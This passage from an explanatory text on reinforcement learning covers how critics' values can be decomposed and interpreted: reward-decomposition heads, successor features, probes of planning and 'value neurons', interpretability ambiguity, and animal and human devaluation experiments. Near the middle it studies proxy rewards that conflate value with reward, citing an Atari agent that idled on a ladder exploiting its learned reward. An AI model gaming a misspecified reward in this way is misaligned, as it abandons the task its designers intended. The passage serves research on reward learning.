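Suppose a table-based critic for the chain has two such heads, one for each part of C's reward in the earlier split, 6 for the task and 4 for novelty. If each head is trained on its own reward, their outputs for A reach the correct 4.86 and 3.24. If the critic learns only from the total reward, each update adds the same correction to both outputs, because both count equally toward the predicted total. Outputs that start at 0 both end at 4.05, while outputs that start at 2 and 0 end at 5.05 and 3.05. The labels "task" and "novelty" then mean nothing, because any difference between the outputs comes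 from their starting values.

Separate heads divide a value by type of reward, but not necessarily by state. The task head in this example stores 4.86, 5.4 and 6, which leave the source of the reward as unclear as the original 8.1, 9 and 10 did. The fruit heads identify the source better because each type of reward occurs in only one place. If the chain's critic had a head for the reward in each state, their values for A would be 0, 0 and 8.1, which are each reward's contribution to A's value.

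#### Which policy does each head describe?

Heads can also predict the agent's future incorrectly. Suppose A offers a choice between a task reward of 10 and a bonus of 6, each one step away, and the agent can collect only one. If each head's value is calculated as if the agent will maximize that head's reward alone, the heads give A values of 9 and 5.4. Their sum is 14.4, but the agent can get at most 9.

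Russell and Zimdars had already found that subagents that learn this way, by Q-learning, can make the whole agent behave suboptimally. The problem disappears if the subagents use Sarsa, which learns the values of the actions the agent actually takes. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried training the heads on the values of a random policy, and this worked best on the fruit task. Those values add up correctly, but they estimate the future rewards of an agent that acts at random.

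Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues wanted heads that would explain an agent's choices (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, 2019). In their method, the agent finds the action with the highest total value in the next state, and every head learns the value of that same action. In the example, the heads would output 9 and 0 for A. The paper proves that in a table-based agent, each head converges to its correct share of the optimal policy's value if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

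They tested this in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the exact values. The heads trained with their method came close to these values, while those of the hybrid architecture stayed far off. The hybrid agent ended up directly below a treasure, walking into a wall until time ran out. Its heads' values explain why it didn't take the treasure. Doing so would have ended the episode, whereas the gold head's value for walking into the wall included gold the agent could still collect, and the treasure head's value for it included the treasure as well.

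Developers can use the same approach in larger systems. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) built separate value estimates into a broad class of algorithms that train a policy and a critic together, and used the estimates to diagnose problems during development. As with the belief maps in the previous section, developers have to choose the categories before training and supply each reward separately.

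### Successor features

Another design separates what the agent expects to encounter from how rewarding it is. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each situation by a list of features, φ(s), and write the reward as a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)·w. The value is then

V(s) = ψ(s)·w,

where ψ(s), the successor features, is the expected discounted sum of the features from s onward. If the features simply mark which state the agent is in, ψ(s) is a row of the matrix M, and w is the list of rewards. When the rewards change but the policy doesn't, the agent can replace w and keep ψ.

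This looks like the separation that an ordinary critic lacks. However, a network that learns both parts only by matching their product to the right values could settle on many different pairs. Suppose the third feature marks being in either B or C, instead of being in C:

| Features | Expected from A | Weights | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, in B, in C | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 8.1 |
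| In A, in B, in B or C | 1, 0.9, 1.71 | 0, −10, 10 | 0, −9, 17.1 |

Both versions give A a value of 8.1 and give the right values for B and C. Someone who found the second version in a network and read its weights as the rewards in A, B and C would wrongly conclude that B carries a penalty of 10. That weight cancels the 10 that the third feature also assigns to B.

For any invertible matrix G, replacing ψ with ψG and w with G⁻¹w leaves every value unchanged, because ψG G⁻¹w = ψw. Training on more tasks doesn't remove this ambiguity if the weights for each task are also learned, because the same G works for every task. Knowing the true weights for enough different tasks would remove it.

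Researchers usually avoid this problem by fixing the features in advance. The successor features must then satisfy their own Bellman equation, with the features in place of the reward, and this equation has only one solution for a given policy. If no feature is a weighted sum of the others, the rewards also determine the weights. Barreto and colleagues note that features not fixed in advance must be learned too, and that any reward function fits their formula if one of the features is the reward itself. In that case, that feature's weight is 1 and its successor feature is the value function, so the split adds no information.

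A related method, the forward-backward representation, learns without features chosen in advance two factors whose product predicts which states the agent will reach. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an extra training term that fixes the relative scale of the factors by pushing the coordinates of one factor to be uncorrelated and equal in size. But rotating both factors together changes neither their product nor this condition, so an individual coordinate has no fixed meaning.

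### What probes and interventions can establish

Most networks have no such labels, so researchers have to interpret their activations, the numbers that their units produce for a given input. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from these activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may not use it. In the table network for the chain, a probe that weights the units for A, B and C by 2, 1 and 0 predicts the distance to C perfectly, although the network never computes distance.

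In an intervention, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output, which can show that the network uses them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined both methods to find out whether an agent can learn to plan without being given a model of its environment. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle where it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid and can easily get a box permanently stuck.

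The researchers looked for two kinds of information about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Probes given the agent's activations far outperformed probes given only the board, and their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the predictions became more accurate as it kept computing.

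To test whether the agent acted on these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Normally the agent takes the short route. They added the probes' learned direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction that pointed toward the long route at its start. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route:

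| Layer | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the activations represent future moves and influence what the agent does. Because the researchers repeated part of the intervention at every step, some of the effect could come from the agent avoiding marked squares as it reached them. But in the examples they show, the whole decoded plan switches to the long route. During training, the agent also became able to benefit from extra thinking time as these representations emerged. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

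A network that contains such a plan holds information that its value output lacks. If researchers decoded the plan "A, then B, then C" from an agent in the chain, and the agent's predictions were right, they would know the transitions and could rule out the jump. Only the line of explanations with different discount rates would remain. They still couldn't choose between the delayed prize, the mixture and the penalty for moving, because the plan is the same in all three. In Sokoban too, an agent could have the same plan whether it gets a reward for each box or only for finishing the level.

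#### Value neurons in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something like a critic inside language models. They trained a probe on a model's activations before it began its answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, which they called value neurons. They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activations track the TD error, here the change in the chance of success after each paragraph of reasoning.

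The researchers then took a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. For one of these layers, they also tested the model on two sets of factual questions, and accuracy changed by less than 4 percentage points.

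The experiment does not show that the model learned these representations from a reward for correct answers. The researchers chose correctness as the reward when they trained the probe, and a probe can find a predictor of correctness in any model whose activations reflect how hard a question is. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons predicted success with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

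The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. For example, in a separate experiment, Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons produced a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, so they probably carried no information about any particular capital.

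Value neurons could be similar. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and acknowledge that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. A more informative test would replace the value neurons' activations with those from a question with a different chance of success, and check whether the model's confidence changes to match.

### Is there only one correct account of a network?

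Suppose a unit in the chain's critic has an activation of 2 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C, and changing it from 2 to 1 while the agent is in A changes the output from 8.1 to 9. The unit could represent the distance to C, or it could equally be a label for the state, which a table converts into a value. Every intervention on the unit fits both accounts, and only an environment with more states could distinguish them. For example, if another state is also one step from C, a unit that represents distance must have the same activation there as in B, but a label could have a different one.

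In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common such ambiguity is in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks. They used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Researchers often first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behavior on its own, and then work out what each unit in it does. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total. The other common approach is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables would. Méloux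 and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Enlarging the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the decline stopped at about four tasks. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues point out that having multiple explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. But someone who wants to infer the training reward from the algorithm has a problem if one explanation fits the delayed prize and another fits immediate rewards.

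Part of the ambiguity arises because researchers can choose how to translate activations into an algorithm's variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. The freedom to mix successor features is a mild case of this problem, and researchers can address both in a similar way, by restricting the allowed translations before they look inside the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts some non-uniqueness, because comparing two interpretations requires a fixed level of detail, and one network can have a different interpretation at each level.

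Later studies reach different conclusions about how much the differences between circuits matter in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found multiple circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These circuits had different parts but were functionally interchangeable, so they may be versions of one explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices on which analysts could reasonably differ, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The two studies produced their circuits in different ways, so both results could be right.

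Some claims about a network are testable even if no complete explanation is unique. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A claim such as "some group of at most three units carries the answer" can be true even if several such groups exist. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, with a statistical guarantee against false certification.

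The number of experiments needed to certify a claim about a network depends on how much evidence each one provides, on average, against the most similar network for which the claim is false. At an error rate of 5%, certification takes at least log(20) divided by this amount, or about 300 experiments if each provides 0.01 units of evidence. Certification is impossible if the experiments provide no evidence against that similar network.

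Inspecting the distance network alone can't establish which reward it was trained on. Training on either the delayed prize or immediate rewards could have produced its weights, and networks with identical weights respond identically to every input and every intervention. To find out how often each kind of reward produces such a network, an engineer would have to train more networks.

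## Can a test show whether a state is valued as a means or as an end, and when does it matter?

A state is valued as an end if its value comes from its own reward, and as a means if its value comes from rewards in later states. In the chain, B is purely a means with the delayed prize, and purely an end if each state gives an immediate reward equal to its value. For many purposes, it doesn't matter which is true.

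### When the difference is harmless

Suppose an agent in A can move to B or to C, and always moves to the state with the higher value. It goes to C, because 10 is more than 9, wherever those two values came from. If rewards depend only on the state, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ E[V(s') | s,a].

The reward r(s) is the same for every action in s, so it doesn't affect how the actions rank, and neither does multiplying by a positive γ. The action with the highest expected next value is therefore best under every rival explanation with the same transition probabilities. If γ is 0, all the actions are equally good, so choosing this one loses no reward.

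Following the critic in this way is also safe. The policy improvement theorem shows that if an agent switches to the action with the highest action value in every state, the true value of every state stays the same or rises. The theorem applies to each explanation separately.

This guarantee does not hold when rewards depend on the action. If moving from A to C gave a reward of −5, that move would be worth 9 − 5 = 4, while moving to B would be worth 8.1. An agent that compared only the values of the next states would still go to C.

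### When the agent plans afresh

The two explanations lead to opposite plans if the agent can now stay in B for as long as it likes and plans afresh with a discount rate of 0.9. If only C gives a reward, staying forever is worth 0 and moving on is worth 9, so the agent should move on. If each state gives a reward equal to its value, staying forever is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90 and moving on is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, so the agent should stay.

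Much smaller differences in reward can have the same effect. If B gives a reward of r and C gives 10, staying is worth 10r and moving on is worth r + 9, so staying is better whenever r is above 1. Suppose an engineer recovers the rewards from the critic but wrongly assumes a discount rate of 0.75. B then seems to give a reward of 9 − 7.5 = 1.5. A planner with a discount rate of 0.9 would calculate that staying is worth 15 and moving on 10.5, so it would stay in B, where it would collect no reward.

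The option of staying at B changes the dynamics, and Skalse and Abate proved that rewards that fit the old data can be badly wrong when the dynamics change. An agent that followed the old critic would still move on to C. The planner goes wrong because it treats B's value as a reward, so it counts the same future reward again at every step.

### Treating means as ends

Reward functions designed by people or trained on human judgments can contain the same mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine how much harm it can do. They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help achieve terminal ones. For example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she chose them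 for her health.

Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. Let r* be the highest average that any policy can achieve. The value V*(s) is the expected sum of the differences between future rewards and r*, when the agent starts in s and acts optimally. (Technically, they discount this sum and let the discount rate approach 1.) A proxy reward r̂, which the agent maximizes in place of the true reward r, conflates reward and value if

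c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive c, some k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The constants c and k allow for changes of scale and level, which don't affect which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. When it is 1, the proxy is equivalent to the value function, as in the immediate-rewards explanation. The definition assumes that r and V* are not already equivalent in this sense.

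#### The three-state example

Their example has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

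With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and collects 19, or about 1.12 per step. If we set the value of the common state to 0, a conflation of 15% gives these proxy rewards:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 1.66 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.83 |

The proxy still ranks the terminal goal far above the instrumental one, but a full cycle now collects 21.50 in 17 steps, or 1.26 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal collects 1.66 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1. The policy that maximizes the proxy changes when conflation reaches about 13%. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, it changes at only 0.2%.

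Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, maximizing the proxy produces the worst possible policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They show that it is enough for ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β². For a conflation of 10%, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. The example with M = 20 shows that these limits are stricter than necessary.

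They identify two features of an environment that make it sensitive to conflation. First, the agent can't often visit the states with high rewards. Second, it can often visit some states that have a high value but give rewards well below average. The chain has both features once the agent can stay in B indefinitely, because B gives no reward and the agent can't return to C after the episode ends there. If the agent in the three-state example could stay at the terminal goal, it would collect a proxy reward of 19.83 per step, and the conflation would do no harm.

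The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many complex environments but leave a general theorem to future work. They also consider their definition too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

#### How reward learning produces the mistake

Developers who learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behavior usually assume that each choice depends only on the rewards within the two clips. People may also consider where a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model in 2024 in which a person adds the value of the final state to the rewards that came before it.

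Suppose someone who values B at 9 and C at 10 compares a move from A to B with a move from A to C. The values differ by 1, so under this model the person chooses the move to C 73% of the time. The fitting method attributes this difference to the rewards in B and C, so it makes C's reward 1 higher than B's. If only C gives a reward, C's reward is actually 10 higher.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the reward function learned from unlimited data equals the value function plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the immediate-rewards explanation. The earlier result that comparisons of short clips reveal almost everything about the reward assumed that people judge clips only by the rewards inside them.

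In the three-state example, a reward function learned in this way leads to the worst policy whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 1/15, the threshold is about 1.08, so even a terminal goal barely worth pursuing is enough. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead.

Marklund and colleagues cite a case from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on learned rewards for Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent can stand on the top rung indefinitely, and the trained agent did so. This case fits both features of a sensitive environment, though nobody has measured how much the learned reward conflated reward with value.

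Designers can reward progress safely by rewarding changes in value instead of value itself. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves that a reward for moving from one level of progress to another sums to zero around every closed loop only if it is a difference, h(new level) − h(old level), for some function h. If the critic's values measured progress, staying in B would earn 9 − 9 = 0. Potential shaping is the discounted version of this reward. If designers add it to the delayed prize, with the critic's values as Φ, staying in B is worth −9 and moving on is worth 0, so moving on is still better by 9.

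### Removing the reward from C

We can test how much of A's value comes from C by removing C's reward and measuring how much A's value changes. A frozen critic will still return 8.1, wherever that value came from, because its weights stay the same and the reward isn't one of its inputs.

The critic therefore has to go on learning. Suppose the agent keeps the same policy and training continues until the values settle. This table also shows a gentler version of the test, which lowers C's reward by 1 instead of removing it:

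| Explanation | A's value after removal | Drop after removal | Drop if C's reward falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed prize | 0 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| Immediate rewards | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Cost of moving | −1.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Risk of ending | 0 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| Jump | −0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Endless circle | 0 | 8.1 | 2.99 |

Removing C's reward lowers A's value by exactly C's contribution to it, M_AC r_C. We can measure this drop without knowing the discount rate, the transitions or the size of the reward. If we instead lower C's reward by 1, A's value drops by M_AC. Dividing the first drop by the second gives C's original reward, r_C. For the endless circle, that is 8.1/2.99, or about 2.71.

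Together, the two versions of the test distinguish all the explanations in the table except the delayed prize and the risk of ending, which an observer could tell apart by counting arrivals at C. The test doesn't show where the rest of A's value comes from. Under the mixture, the remaining 5.6 comes partly from A's own reward and partly from B's, and only a second test on B would show how much each contributes. Even a remaining value of 0 could be the sum of 5 from A and −5 from B.

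Anyone who can edit the reward function can usually read the rewards from it directly. The test is more useful when someone can change a reward but can't see its size, as with how rewarding an animal finds food. It also helps when the rewards are known but the dynamics are too complicated for anyone to calculate M.

#### What has to stay the same

The drop equals C's contribution only if the policy, the transitions, the discount rate and all other rewards stay the same. Suppose the agent can also move from A to a state D, which gives a reward of 6 and ends the episode. That route is worth 5.4, so the agent doesn't take it while C gives a reward of 10. If the agent can switch to D after C's reward is removed, A's value drops from 8.1 to 5.4 instead of to 0. An observer who overlooked the switch would calculate C's contribution as 2.7.

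The agent also has to keep visiting A and B, and the observer has to wait for their values to update, because values left over from the old reward can briefly make B or A look like the source of the reward. A replay buffer can prolong the wait by training the critic on old records in which C still gives a reward of 10. Exploration bonuses and automatic reward rescaling can change the other rewards during the test.

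If a critic shares features between states, removing C's reward can lower its estimate of A's value even if none of A's true value came from C. Suppose the discount rate is 0, so the true values of A and C are their own rewards, 8.1 and 10. If the two states share a single feature and receive equally many updates, the critic gives both a value of 9.05, the average. After C's reward disappears, both estimates fall to 4.05, although A gives the same reward as before.

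A comparison run helps with some of these problems. The engineer trains two copies of the agent for the same length of time, one with C's reward and one without, and compares A's value in the two. This controls for drift that would have happened anyway, but not for the effects of a changed policy or shared features.

### Tests based only on behavior

An observer who can't see an agent's values can change a reward and watch whether the agent's choices change. *The LoCA Regret* used a test with two end states to measure how much more training different agents needed after they learned that one reward had fallen. The score was the number of training steps, in thousands, weighted by the share of failed tests. An agent that planned thoroughly with a learned model needed no more training. An agent that used the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state scored 1.7, while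 Sarsa scored 14.9 and Q-learning 39.5.

An agent that fails to adapt may still have a model of where rewards come from. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems that learn models of their environment, also adapted poorly. In a simple grid, three planning agents learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted. It updated the values of randomly chosen states, so the changed reward could affect the values of states the agent hadn't recently visited. Of the other two, one updated only the value of the current state, and the other predicted two steps ahead, but its predictions were still based on its old behavior.

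*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different test, based on whether an outcome is a reason for an agent's action. In its simplest form, an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money doesn't intend to destroy his neighbor's car, because he would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

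This test deliberately counts means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it could skip that step if the beans were guaranteed. An observer can separate means from ends by guaranteeing the later outcome and seeing whether the agent still seeks the earlier one. Suppose the agent in A can reach C through B or through an empty corridor of the same length. The agent has no preference between the routes if only C gives a reward, but goes through B if B gives one too.

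Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral test matches the agent's actual reasons if the agent responds optimally to every relevant change and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. An agent that acts on stored values doesn't respond this way, at least until it has learned new ones, and psychologists use this failure to respond to detect habits.

### Devaluing food for rats

In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. Next, the experimenters make the pellets less attractive by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing leads to.

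Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the results with two systems. One searches through the likely consequences of each action, so it takes the food's new value into account at once. The other stores a single number per action, as a critic does, and that number stays the same until the animal experiences the action's new result. The experiments they review found the following:

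| Training | Action | Did devaluation reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Pressing the lever | Yes |
| Extensive, one action and one food | Pressing the lever | No |
| Extensive, two actions and two foods | Pressing the lever or pulling a chain | Yes |
| Extensive | Entering the magazine | Yes, on weaker evidence |

According to their theory, the brain uses whichever system has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. The search system makes better use of limited experience, so its estimates are more certain early on. But each step of the search adds some error, so its estimates are less certain for actions further from the reward. In their simulations, stored values came to control the lever press after long training, but not magazine entry, which is one step closer to the food. With two actions and two foods, there was less experience with each, and the search system kept control.

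Brain damage affects the two systems separately. Rats without normal dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, removes this sensitivity even after only moderate training.

The effect of training is not always so orderly. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days of training, but not after 2 or 16. The groups had only 10 or 11 rats each.

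Testing without food, like reading a frozen critic, doesn't show why a rat values pressing. A rat that keeps pressing may be using an old value that came from the food, or it may find pressing rewarding in itself. The experimenters could distinguish the two by delivering the devalued food again. If the rat then gradually stopped pressing, the value had come from the food. If it pressed as much as ever, pressing would seem to have some value of its own.

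### Devaluation and revaluation in people

Psychologists have had trouble reproducing the effect of long training in people. A study by Tricomi and colleagues found it, but three later studies did not. Many participants in the later studies kept responding for food they had supposedly eaten their fill of, and some researchers concluded that a single day of training had already created habits.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the food hadn't lost its value for these people, who might have wanted to save it for later. So they used money instead of food and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Of 107 participants, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Longer training didn't make participants less sensitive to the change. A cluster analysis put 71 people in a responsive group and 36 in a less responsive one,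 which rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant. The more the devaluation had changed someone's ratings, the more their behavior tended to change (correlation 0.32). Anyone who removes a reward to test a value therefore has to check that the reward is gone for the individual being tested.

Changing transitions as well as rewards can reveal more about what a person has stored. Suppose three agents have learned the chain. Each then learns, starting only from B, either that C no longer gives a reward or that B no longer leads to C. Before any of them returns to A, they value it as follows:

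| What the agent stores | Value of A after C loses its reward | Value of A after B stops leading to C |
|---|---|---|
| Finished values | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Expected visits (the matrix M) and rewards | 0 | 8.1 |
| Single-step transitions and rewards | 0 | 0 |

The agent that stores M recalculates A's value from the new rewards, but the row of M for A still predicts 0.81 visits to C. In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues introduced a task that compares how people respond to these two kinds of change. Their results suggested that people use something like M.

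Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, adapted the task for 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at high-risk levels. Over 24 trials, participants first learned which of four paths through ten states was best. In nine more trials, they started partway along and discovered a change in the rewards or the transitions. They then chose again from the beginning five times, without feedback. Half of the participants searched a virtual apartment for cash, and the other half collected drinks in a virtual bar.

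Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, the estimated odds of switching to the new best path were about 1,190 times as high after a change in reward as after a change in transitions. The model estimates odds for an individual, so this ratio exaggerates the difference for the group as a whole. After a change in transitions, people switched no more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same.

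When a new reward appeared in a state that people had rarely visited, they adapted just as well as to other changes in reward. This doesn't fit the simplest version of M, in which their stored visit counts for that state would be close to zero and they would ignore the reward. Musial and colleagues suggest that people might store the visits expected under random choices instead of under their own policy. A planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions could also produce this pattern. The first account fitted somewhat better, but the data couldn't rule out the second.

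High-risk and low-risk drinkers didn't differ in how much they used this strategy. But both groups seemed to rely more on finished values in the bar, so whether a person responds to a changed reward may depend on where the test takes place.
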